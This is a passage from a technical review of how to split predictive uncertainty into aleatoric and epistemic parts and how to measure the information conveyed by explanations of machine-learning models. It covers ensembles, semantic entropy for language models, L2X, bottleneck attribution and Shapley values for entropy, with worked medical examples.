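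A5 does fail, but by less than the published figures suggest. Wimmer and colleagues compare uniform beliefs over 0.3 to 0.7 and over 0.45 to 0.85, and report epistemic uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Integrating the entropy directly gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits. The difference is larger near the edge, where a uniform belief over 0.6 to 1 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.068 bits. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since a doctor may care more about the gap between a 1% and a 10% risk than about the gap between 46% and 55%.

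Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding the two parts. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum of 1 bit. Subtracting the second from the first would leave no noise, although the outcome may well be noisy. They conclude that the difference between ideal measures could at best be a lower bound on the noise. The entropy split avoids this result only by assigning 0.72 bits to noise before there is any evidence of noise.

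### Ignorance of the outcome or of the probability?

Much of the dispute is about what the epistemic part should measure. When a model's belief about a patient's probability of illness is uniform, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. If the exact probability were known, the outcome would still have an entropy of 0.72 bits on average. The difference of 0.28 bits correctly measures how much knowing the probability would help in predicting this patient's outcome, but it is a poor measure of how uncertain the model is about the probability.

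Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much one observed outcome would reveal about the parameters. This makes it suitable for active learning, where a developer can pay an expert to label only a few cases. Both ensembles have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but a label is useful only where the members output 0.9 and 0.1. If that patient turns out to be ill, the first member becomes nine times as plausible as the second. Where both members output 0.5, either outcome leaves them as plausible as before. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise point out that choosing cases by total entropy uses labels on cases that are merely noisy.

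For a doctor deciding whether to rely on the model, a low epistemic score would be falsely reassuring if it came from a belief spread evenly over every possible risk. Showing the doctor the range of the ensemble members' predictions may be more useful than any single number.

### Pairwise divergence and variance

Other measures treat disagreement differently. One averages the KL divergence over all ordered pairs of members, including each member with itself:

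pairwise KL = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i‖p_j)

Its supporters avoid comparing members with their average because the average of a few members may be far from the prediction of a full Bayesian analysis. Another measure is the variance of the predicted probability. The table compares the measures, with the first two in bits.

| Belief about the probability of illness | Mutual information | Pairwise KL | Variance |
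|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 or 0.85 | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.16 |
| 1 or 0 | 1 | Infinite | 0.25 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.083 |

For small disagreements, pairwise KL is about twice the mutual information, so the two measures rank cases almost identically. Their rankings differ when one member gives a label almost no probability and another doesn't, because that pair can dominate the average KL. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a version that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each member of a pair with the pair's midpoint and can't exceed 1 bit. This version is more stable but less sensitive to disagreement.

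Sale and colleagues build their measure from variance, one label at a time. For label k with predicted probability θ_k,

average θ_k × (1 − average θ_k) = E[θ_k(1 − θ_k)] + Var(θ_k)

with the total on the left and the aleatoric and epistemic parts on the right. Variance ignores location, so it satisfies A5. But it still gives the uniform belief only a third of the epistemic uncertainty of the split between 0 and 1, so it doesn't answer the objection about complete ignorance.

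Treating each label separately can show which data to collect. In one scan of a cancer patient, Sale and colleagues found little uncertainty about melanoma but a lot of both kinds about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then collect more examples of only those two diseases.

The weakness of variance is that it almost vanishes for rare labels. If the average probability of a disease is 1%, the variance can't exceed 0.0099, however much the members disagree. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, correct for this by dividing by the average probability μ_k:

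C_k = Var(p_k) / (2μ_k)

The sum of these terms over all labels is approximately the mutual information in nats. Two members that output 0% and 2% have the same variance as two that output 49% and 51%, but C_k is 50 times as large for the first pair. Toure and Stephens present A3 as an advantage of their sum over exact mutual information, but exact mutual information has the same property.

They tested the measure on nearly 40,000 retinal photographs, using it to decide which cases of diabetic eye disease to refer to a doctor. Referring by C_k for the dangerous grades reduced the risk of missing such a case by 34.7% compared with mutual information. Some of this gain probably comes from focusing on the dangerous grades, because ordinary mutual information doesn't distinguish confusion about them from confusion about harmless ones.

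When the task is only to recognise unfamiliar inputs, the choice of measure seems to matter little. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on one set of images and tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher on another. In four tests, the AUROCs of mutual information and variance differed by at most 0.013.

### What makes ensemble members disagree?

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement comes from the random choices in training. It isn't obvious why this should measure a lack of data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, investigated the question with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates drawing a new dataset by giving the existing examples random weights. They retrained networks on many reweighted datasets, with several random starts for each, and split the resulting mutual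 information exactly in two:

epistemic = part from the data + part from random starts

For ordinary statistical models, Jain and Bates proved that the bootstrap estimate approaches the true mutual information as the dataset grows, and that both shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples. They assume that the model can represent the true probabilities and has only one best setting of its parameters, and they acknowledge that these assumptions are doubtful for neural networks.

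The table gives the average size of two quantities relative to the part from random starts.

| Task | Part from the data | Deep ensemble's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

So a deep ensemble captures the larger part, which comes from randomness in training, but misses the smaller part that comes from the data. The data's true share may be even lower, particularly on ImageNet, where the researchers could run only four random starts per dataset. An average over four starts still contains some randomness from training, which then counts as an effect of the data.

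Jain and Bates think this explains why deep ensembles work well. It also fits poorly with the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. They suggest that averaging more networks may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting more examples.

### Mistakes that all members share

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that researchers shouldn't choose uncertainty measures by axioms at all. They start from a loss function and derive the measures from it. Ordinary log loss draws outcomes from the real world and scores the model's probabilities. Their "subjective" version does the reverse, drawing outcomes from the model and scoring the true probabilities p. Averaged over the members, it splits into three parts:

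expected subjective loss = KL(p̄‖p) + I(Y;Θ) + H(Y|Θ)

The last two terms are the usual epistemic and aleatoric parts. Replacing log loss with squared error gives the variance measures of Sale and colleagues. On this view, mutual information fails A5 because log loss penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 1, and anyone who insists on A5 is asking for a different loss. This convincingly explains why the measures differ, but it does not settle which loss a hospital should choose. Under both losses, the uniform belief scores below the split between 0 and 1.

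The first term, which Alamri and colleagues call bias, is the divergence of the average prediction from the truth. If two members both output 0.9 and the true rate is 50%, the bias is 0.53 bits and the epistemic part is zero. If they output 0.9 and 0.1, the average is correct, so the bias is zero and the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. The subjective loss is 1 bit in both cases, but only the disagreement can be detected without knowing the true rate.

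Researchers disagree about whether a shared mistake counts as epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues keep it separate because nobody can compute it from the model alone. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) include it because better training could remove it. For *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, they built 13 datasets with real features but artificial outcomes, so the correct amount of each kind of uncertainty is known. According to Alamri and colleagues, standard methods' estimates on these datasets followed the spread of plausible predictions but responded only weakly to bias. Spread and bias both matter to a user who wants to know whether the model can be wrong, which is a reason to check an ensemble's calibration on real outcomes as well as its disagreement.

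### Can the two parts be separated in practice?

Wimmer and colleagues ran ensembles of ten networks on two image datasets while varying the amount of training data and the image resolution. They compared deep ensembles with the Laplace approximation, which trains one network and then draws nearby parameter values from a bell curve. The uncertainties below are fractions of the maximum.

| Images | Method | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
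|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% of training data | Deep ensemble | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, all training data | Deep ensemble | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, 1% of training data | Deep ensemble | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 1% of training data | Laplace | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| MNIST, 5% of full resolution | Deep ensemble | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, 5% of full resolution | Laplace | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

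On CIFAR-10, the estimate of noise fell from 0.71 to 0.05 as the training set grew, although the kind of image stayed the same. Most of the initial "noise" must therefore have been ignorance. A likely reason is that each network, trained on too few images, spreads its probability over several labels. If all ten networks do this in similar ways, the formula counts the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric.

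At the lowest resolution, the two methods give roughly the same total uncertainty but split it differently into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The deep ensemble's epistemic part stays low, which Wimmer and colleagues find odd. This seems the more reasonable result, though, because shrinking an image to a few pixels destroys information that no amount of data can restore. Since the split depends this much on the method, a user can't treat it as a property of the images.

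Another common test is to measure the correlation between the two estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports rank correlations of up to 0.91, which suggests that the two estimates contain mostly the same information. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) finds absolute correlations between 0.01 and 0.08 in object tracking. Low correlation is weak evidence that noise and ignorance have been separated, though, because replacing one estimate with random numbers would also produce it. The true quantities may also well be correlated, for example if blurred images are rare in the training data.

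A more informative test is to change one source of uncertainty and check whether only the matching estimate responds. Toure and Stephens added wrong labels to the training data, which should raise only the aleatoric part. When they trained the whole network in a Bayesian way, their sum of C_k responded less to the wrong labels than mutual information did. Both measures did much worse on networks that reused features from earlier training. They conclude that how a method represents uncertainty about the parameters matters at least as much as the formula applied afterwards.

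Training the two estimates on different targets can also help. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) fits one part of the network to prediction errors and a separate part to ambiguity in the labels, and reports a substantially lower correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) compares the aleatoric estimate with disagreement among human labellers. Removing the part trained on ambiguity cut the correlation between them from 0.785 to 0.356 and left the epistemic estimate unchanged. This kind of training costs more because it needs several people's labels for the same case.

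### Semantic entropy and language models

Training ten large language models to measure their disagreement is rarely affordable. It is much cheaper to ask one model the same question several times, and its answers can vary because it picks tokens partly at random. The entropy of the resulting texts isn't very useful, however, because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Vienna" and "She was born in Vienna."

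Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the answers first. A second language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question, and answers that do so go into the same group. If p(c) is the total probability of group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Suppose ten answers about a composer's birthplace are all worded differently, but six mean Vienna, three mean Prague and one means Graz. The entropy over wordings is 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten samples, while the entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, is 1.30 bits. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues brought the method to wide attention. It reported that semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than the entropy over wordings did.

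Semantic entropy measures only how much a model's answers differ in meaning, so its main weakness is that it misses errors the model makes consistently. If all ten answers name Prague, the semantic entropy is zero whether or not Prague is correct. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it, just as ensemble members can share a mistake. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all come from the same model.

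Semantic entropy also can't separate noise from ignorance, because all the samples come from a single setting of the parameters and don't show how other plausible settings would answer. If a model is asked for any prime number below 10 and picks evenly among the four correct answers, its semantic entropy is 2 bits. The entropy is also 2 bits if the model hasn't learned where someone was born and guesses evenly among four places.

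This problem is serious for language models in general. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues in which existing uncertainty estimators performed close to chance on truly ambiguous questions. High scores on questions with a single correct answer therefore don't show that a method detects ignorance.

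Grünefeld and colleagues try to recover the epistemic part from one model without sampling. They ask how much the probability p of an answer would change if the parameters shifted slightly. With g as the gradient of p with respect to the parameters, and Σ as the covariance that describes the plausible shifts,

Var(p) ≈ gᵀΣg ≈ σ²‖g‖²

The second step assumes that every parameter is equally uncertain, with variance σ², and independent of the others. Since σ² is the same for all questions, the squared length of the gradient is enough to rank the questions. The aleatoric part is p(1 − p). For longer answers, the method averages over the tokens.

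The assumption of equal uncertainty is crude, but the alternatives require the training data, which developers of large models seldom release. When Grünefeld and colleagues estimated Σ from text on a single subject, the estimate understated the uncertainty about that subject. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the ranking that assumed equal uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the ranking based on all the data, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the single-subject estimates. On small artificial problems where a near-exact Bayesian calculation was possible, the rank correlation between the gradient estimate and the calculated epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

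The results on real questions are modest. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the combination of the two parts predicted correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.63. This was the highest score among the methods compared, but it is too low for a user to rely on for a single answer. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the combination was close to chance. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the gradient detects conflict between plausible answers but not gaps in memory.

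## How much information does an explanation convey?

A doctor who has used the same diagnostic model for years may be able to guess its score before seeing it, so an explanation of the score tells that doctor little. A new colleague may learn a lot from the same explanation. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, turned this difference into a measure. If ŷ is the prediction and u is what the user already knows about the case, an explanation e is worth

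I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ|u) − H(ŷ|u, e)

This is a conditional mutual information, the average number of bits by which the explanation reduces the user's uncertainty about the prediction.

An explanation can't convey more information than H(ŷ|u), the user's uncertainty about the score beforehand. Among the 1,000 patients, half have a score of 0.95 and half 0.05. Someone who knows nothing about a patient has 1 bit of uncertainty about the score, so an explanation can convey up to 1 bit. It conveys 0 bits to a doctor who can always predict the score, and at most 0.47 bits to one who guesses right for 90% of patients in each group.

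The statement "the score is 0.95" also gets the full 1 bit under this measure, although it explains nothing. So does the patient's complete record, because the record determines the score. Jung and Nardelli therefore accept only explanations from a restricted set. They leave open which set to use, a choice that trades off how much an explanation conveys against how easy it is to understand. The measure also assumes an ideal reader, as Shannon information always does. One way to fix this would be to use V-information with a family of readers that resembles the user.

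In their main example, an explanation is a list of at most s features. Suppose a model outputs 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, where the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the explanation can list only one feature. A user who knows none of the features learns most from x₁, which cuts the variance of the output from 14 to 5 and conveys ½ log₂(14/5), or 0.74 bits. Listing x₁ conveys nothing to a user who already knows it. The best choice for that user is x₂, which cuts the variance from 5 to 1 and conveys 1.16 bits. Jung and Nardelli showed that the best list can be found by regressing the model's output on u and at most s features, and keeping the features that give the smallest squared error.

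The algorithm needs the user to supply u for every training case, and u is a single number, which captures little of what a doctor knows. Jung and Nardelli's only experiment predicts the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby pixels. It uses the average brightness of those pixels as u, and the results appear only in a code notebook. No users took part, so the paper has no evidence that people understand a prediction better when its explanation has a higher score in bits.

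### L2X: choosing a few informative features

Jung and Nardelli built on L2X (short for "learning to explain"), an earlier method that ignores the user's knowledge but chooses different features for each case. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, look for the k features that maximise

I(X_S; Y)

where S is the chosen set, X_S holds the values of its features, and Y is a label drawn from the model's own probabilities. Computing this directly is infeasible, so L2X maximises a lower bound by training two extra networks together:

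1. A selector reads the whole case and gives each feature an importance score.
2. The program draws k features at random, favouring those with high scores, and sets all the others to zero.
3. A predictor estimates the original model's output from what is left.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the predictor's log loss.

During training, L2X replaces the choice between keeping and dropping a feature with a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax, because the choice itself has no gradient. Once trained, the selector explains a new case in one pass, while LIME and SHAP may need thousands of runs of the original model.

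The main experiment used a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words. When the researchers blanked out everything except ten words chosen by L2X, the model gave the same classification on over 90% of reviews. People who saw only those ten words agreed with the model on 84.4% of reviews, excluding those whose selected words they considered neutral.

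### How a selector can encode the answer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found a serious flaw in this design. They had L2X select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The brightness of one pixel can't provide enough information for that. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the result in its choice of pixel. An image has 784 pixels, so the choice can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

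The same trick works on the patients. A selector could show the fever for everyone with a high score and the blood marker for everyone with a low one. The choice alone would then reveal the score, whatever the values were, and the explanation would earn its full 1 bit. Limiting the number of features therefore doesn't prevent an explanation from restating the prediction. (Jung and Nardelli's algorithm avoids the problem by showing a given user the same features in every case, but then the explanation can't adapt to the patient.)

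Jethani and colleagues also proved that such selectors tend to omit features whose only role is to decide which other features matter. They give the example of troponin, a sign of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can leave troponin out because selecting the heart scan already indicates that troponin was abnormal.

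The proposed remedy is to train the predictor separately on randomly chosen features, so that it never learns to infer the label from which features were selected. EVAL-X uses such a predictor to test the selections of any method, and REAL-X trains a selector to work with one. The table shows the accuracy on handwritten digits. INVASE is a method related to L2X that sets the number of selected features separately for each case.

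| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

When EVAL-X evaluates the pixels chosen by L2X, its predictions are hardly better than guessing. REAL-X loses much less accuracy, and that loss may occur because its selector has learned to exploit errors in its own predictor. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

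REAL-X can still present one-sided evidence. Suppose a model follows the majority of eleven equally reliable tests, and six of them point to health. A selector can show three of the six and none of the five that point to illness. If the other eight results were coin tosses, the majority would point to health 86% of the time, so EVAL-X would score this explanation highly. But the explanation doesn't show how close the vote was, which a doctor would probably want to know.

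Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, went back to training both networks together but changed what replaces a missing feature. L2X and INVASE use zero, and the zero can itself become a signal. Ellinson and colleagues imagine a café whose profit depends on hot chocolate in cold weather and on iced drinks in warm weather. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a temperature of zero means "warm". Temperature then looks unimportant on all those days. Hide&Seek instead mixes each feature x_j with a value x̂_j drawn at random from the data:

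z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j

The selector chooses each m_j between 0 and 1. Training minimises the predictor's log loss plus a penalty on the average m_j. The penalty starts near zero and grows, so that the networks first learn to predict and then to leave features out.

Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which one feature determines which of the others matter. Hide&Seek identified that feature in a median of 100% of cases, compared with about 58% for L2X and 51% for INVASE. Their theory predicts 50% for a selector that fully exploits the zeros. REAL-X also reached 100%, but Hide&Seek ran in 5 seconds instead of 76 and usually selected fewer irrelevant features. On strongly correlated data about credit card customers, with artificial labels of the same kind, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

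The guarantee against encoding holds only if the random values fit the rest of the case. Hide&Seek draws each value separately, which can create impossible combinations. A powerful predictor could learn to recognise these as replacements. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this, even when they made the artificial features highly correlated.

### Bottleneck attribution: counting the bits let through

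Noise can also limit an explanation gradually, without a separate predictor that might learn a code. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add it to the activations R in one layer of a trained image classifier:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε has the same mean and variance as the activations usually have. Where λ is 1 the activation passes unchanged, and where it is 0 only noise gets through. For each image, the method, called information bottleneck attribution (IBA), searches for the values of λ that minimise

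log loss for the target class + β × E[KL(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))]

where Q is the distribution of pure noise. The KL term is an upper bound on I(R;Z), the information that the noisy activations keep about the original ones. For an activation one standard deviation above its mean, λ = 0.5 lets through 0.64 bits. The explanation is a map of these bits over the image. A larger β gives a sparser map, and if β is too large the network can no longer classify the image.

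If a region gets 0 bits, the network can classify the image without it. Schulz and colleagues note that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, the method may discard one because the other is enough. So the map shows sufficient evidence for the classification, but not necessarily all the evidence the network uses.

The unit is also easy to misread, because the bits measure how precisely the rest of the network receives the activations, not how much each pixel reveals about the class. In one photograph, monkeys' faces were assigned up to 3 bits per pixel. Naming one of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet dataset takes at most 10 bits, so if these bits were about the class, four pixels at 3 bits each would be more than enough to identify it.

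Schulz and colleagues tested IBA on 11,849 images in which people had drawn a box around the object. For a box of n pixels, they counted how many of the n highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. On one network, IBA's share was 62%, compared with 47% for the best earlier method and 17% for random scores. In a second test, which removes parts of the image in order of importance, IBA only roughly matched the best earlier method, even though they had tuned its settings on that test. The box test assumes that the network relies on the object itself. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, an explanation that correctly highlights the tracks will score badly.

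Recent bottleneck methods explain models that match images with text. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) removes β because it can make explanations unstable, and adds up what each part of the image loses as the bottleneck closes. For images, it tracks the similarity between the picture and its caption, so the results are no longer in bits.

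*TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026) addresses captions that don't fit the picture. An ordinary bottleneck highlights something even if the caption describes a different scene. TIB estimates how reliable each image–caption pair is, then adds more noise and fits less closely when the estimate is low. The table shows how well the highlighted area matched the correct one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. M2IB is an earlier bottleneck method for image–text models, and NIB is the 2025 method without β.

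| Method | Correct captions | Captions with altered details |
|---|---|---|
| NIB | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| M2IB | 14.2% | 8.7% |
| TIB | 16.3% | 11.8% |

TIB did best, and its advantage was larger when the captions were wrong. But an overlap of 16% is poor, so none of these maps reliably shows where the object is.

All these methods add noise to a network trained without such noise, so it may not respond as it normally would. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) avoids this by building the bottlenecks into an image model's attention before training. However, this means the method explains a new model and can't be applied to one already in use.

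### Rate-distortion explanation: the smallest part that is enough

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, ask how much of the input one can randomise without changing the output. They keep the features in a set S, replace the others with random values, and measure the distortion

D(S) = ½ E[(original score − score after replacement)²]

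The explanation is the smallest set of features whose distortion is at most ε. The idea comes from lossy compression, where a coder looks for the shortest description that still allows a good reconstruction. Here, description length is measured in features rather than bits.

Suppose a model outputs 1 (ill) if test A is positive or if tests B and C are both positive, and 0 otherwise. A patient tests positive on all three, and a coin toss replaces any result the explanation leaves out.

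| Results kept | Chance that the output stays 1 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.1875 |
| B | 75% | 0.125 |
| B and C | 100% | 0 |
| A | 100% | 0 |

If no distortion is allowed, the answer is A alone. B and C together are also enough, and neither can be dropped, so a search that starts with all three results and discards them one at a time could stop at B and C and miss the smaller set.

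With hundreds of pixels, there are far too many sets to check. Macdonald and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest than the full set of features. Although this result concerns the worst case, it justifies an approximate method. Their method gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, mixes the feature with noise in that proportion, as Hide&Seek later did, and minimises the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the weights. It estimates the distortion by tracking the mean and variance of the activations from layer to layer instead of running the network on many random inputs.

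To test the result, the researchers started from random images and restored the original pixels in order of importance. On handwritten digits, distortion fell faster with rate-distortion explanation than with seven other methods, including LIME and SHAP. On colour photographs, it fell fastest only at first, and other methods did better once more of the image was restored. The test favours rate-distortion explanation because it is the only one of these methods that minimises distortion.

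*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) revives the idea but looks for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's internal representation of an image, filling the gaps with blurred context or a distractor. The pixels must also work after the program warps, flips or recolours the image, so an accidental pattern is less likely to succeed.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) requires the prediction to stay the same for every value of the missing features within a set range, whereas Macdonald and colleagues required this only on average. Proving this guarantee is more practical for neural additive models, which compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results. The paper distinguishes between explanations from which no feature can be dropped, like B and C, and the smallest possible explanations, like A.

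### Information about the output and about the truth

A patient usually cares less about the model's score than about the illness. An explanation that lets someone work out the score exactly conveys very different amounts of information depending on what that person wants to know:

| Question | Information conveyed |
|---|---|
| What is the model's score? | 1 bit |
| Which label would a random draw from the model's probabilities give? | 0.714 bits |
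| Is the patient ill? | 0.278 bits |

L2X uses the second question. The second and third answers would be equal if the model were calibrated, but it is overconfident, so L2X's measure would be more than twice the information the explanation holds about the illness. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) concludes that L2X's information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the model's probabilities are the true ones. That is right for information about the patient, but the interpretation holds for information about the model's own output whether or not the model is correct, because L2X learns from labels that come from the model, as *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) points out.

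The difference matters most when the model is wrong, because an explanation that conveys the output more effectively also passes on the model's mistake more effectively. For each of the 100 healthy patients with a score of 0.95, an explanation that reveals the score still conveys 1 bit about the output, but it conveys −1.32 bits about the patient's true condition, the same as the pointwise V-information of the score. A reader who takes the 0.95 at face value gets only −3.32 bits.

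The film reviews show the same conflict. Chen and colleagues print the key words for a negative Bollywood film review that the model classified as positive. If the words explain the model well, a reader should also wrongly conclude that the review is positive. The researchers counted people as correct when they agreed with the model, so we can learn little from the 84.4% about how well people judged the reviews. If the model was right on 90% of these reviews, people's accuracy could have been anywhere from 74.4% to 94.4%.

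Some methods can explain either a trained model's outputs or the real labels. Jethani and colleagues note that the selector can learn from either, but in their experiments, as in those of Ellinson and colleagues, it learned from labels. The radiologists' ranking is therefore evidence that REAL-X finds signs of an enlarged heart, but not that it can explain why some other model made a diagnosis. A blood marker that a model ignores could explain the label very well, but it wouldn't explain that model's output.

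Bottleneck attribution requires the same choice, because its log loss needs a target class. If a network classifies a wolf as a dog and the target is "wolf", the map will show evidence that might have led to the right answer. The map can show what supported the mistake only if the target is "dog". Rate-distortion explanation can preserve the score for the class that the network predicted. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses an extension called CartoonX in this way to show what supported a network's predictions on images that it misclassified.

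## Can an explanation account for uncertainty and be calibrated itself?

SHAP can explain why a model gives a patient a 60% chance of illness, but a doctor may also want to know why the prediction isn't more certain. The two explanations can involve different features. For example, a high blood marker might raise the predicted chance of illness, while a blurred scan might make the prediction less certain.

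### Shapley values for entropy

SHAP applies the Shapley formula to f(S), the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The same formula works for any other quantity v(S) that has a value for every set S. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, use an entropy instead:

v(S) = E[H(Y|X) | X_S = x_S]

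This is the average entropy of the predictions for cases that share the patient's values on the features in S. The contributions add up to the entropy of this patient's prediction minus the average entropy over all patients, so a positive contribution means the feature made the prediction less certain than usual.

Suppose a model uses a blood marker and the sharpness of a scan, and all four combinations are equally common. These are its probabilities of illness:

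| | Sharp scan | Blurred scan |
|---|---|---|
| High marker | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Low marker | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The marker determines which label the model predicts, and the sharpness changes only its confidence. For a patient with a high marker and a blurred scan, the contributions depend on the choice of v:

| Quantity v | Marker | Scan | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of illness (SHAP) | +0.175 | −0.075 | +0.100 |
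| Average entropy of the predictions | 0 bits | +0.251 bits | +0.251 bits |
| Entropy of the average prediction | −0.109 bits | +0.080 bits | −0.029 bits |

In the second row, the average entropy is 0.720 bits both for all patients and for those with a high marker, so the marker contributes nothing. It is 0.971 bits for patients with blurred scans, so the scan accounts for all of the difference. The third row uses another of Watson and colleagues' definitions, v(S) = H(Y|x_S). Here the marker reduces uncertainty, because learning that it is high moves the prediction from 50% to 75%. The second row explains why this prediction is less certain than most, while the third explains how the uncertainty changed from what it was before anything was known about the patient. Watson and colleagues use the second definition in their experiments.

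Ordinary SHAP also gives some indication of the uncertainty, because the blurred scan counts against whichever label the model predicts. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) uses this effect to find the words that lower a language model's confidence. For one text, the model was 69% confident that the tone was positive, and removing "dreadful" and "hard" raised its confidence to 93%. This method doesn't work for numerical predictions. If an outcome follows a bell curve with one feature as its mean and another as its standard deviation, SHAP gives the second feature no credit, even though that feature determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

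Watson and colleagues' most informative test uses artificial data with ten features, five of which determine the average outcome and the other five the amount of noise. When they explained the noise, the five features that determine the average were irrelevant, and 90% of each one's contributions lay between about −0.05 and 0.13. The ranges for the relevant features were wider, from −0.23 to 0.30 at the narrowest and −0.48 to 1.03 at the widest. With half the data missing, the contributions still ranked relevant features above irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.68.

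In another test, Watson and colleagues slightly disturbed one feature in each of four real datasets, and the entropy contributions identified the disturbed feature without labels. This could help a hospital find which instrument has started to drift. They judged these results from plots, as they did their results on handwritten digits. There, the upper loop of a 9 reduced epistemic uncertainty and the odd angle of an 8 increased it.

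### Hidden features make scores unreliable

These methods explain the entropy of the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Among the 1,000 patients, a score of 0.95 implies an entropy of 0.286 bits, but the outcomes of patients with that score have an entropy of 0.722 bits. Recalibration would correct this for complete records. However, LIME and SHAP also run the model on records with some features hidden or replaced, and a model that was not trained on such records can be badly overconfident about them.

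Suppose a model uses two features, a fever and a marker, to predict illness, and is calibrated on complete records. It gives a patient a score of 0.80. It outputs 0.50 when both features are hidden or only the fever is visible. With only the marker visible, it outputs 0.95, although just 75% of such patients are ill. The Shapley contributions are then +0.375 for the marker and −0.075 for the fever. If we correct the 0.95 to 0.75, they become +0.275 and +0.025. The fever changes from evidence against illness to weak evidence for it, even though the score for the complete record stays the same.

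In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) made an early attempt to measure how calibration affects explanations. They recalibrated image classifiers on three datasets, and temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.07–0.20 to 0.02–0.05. They used four methods to explain the classifiers' predictions on 2,500 images per dataset before and after recalibration. Two of the methods, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, run the model on altered images, and the other two use gradients. To test the explanations, they blurred the pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell from its starting value.

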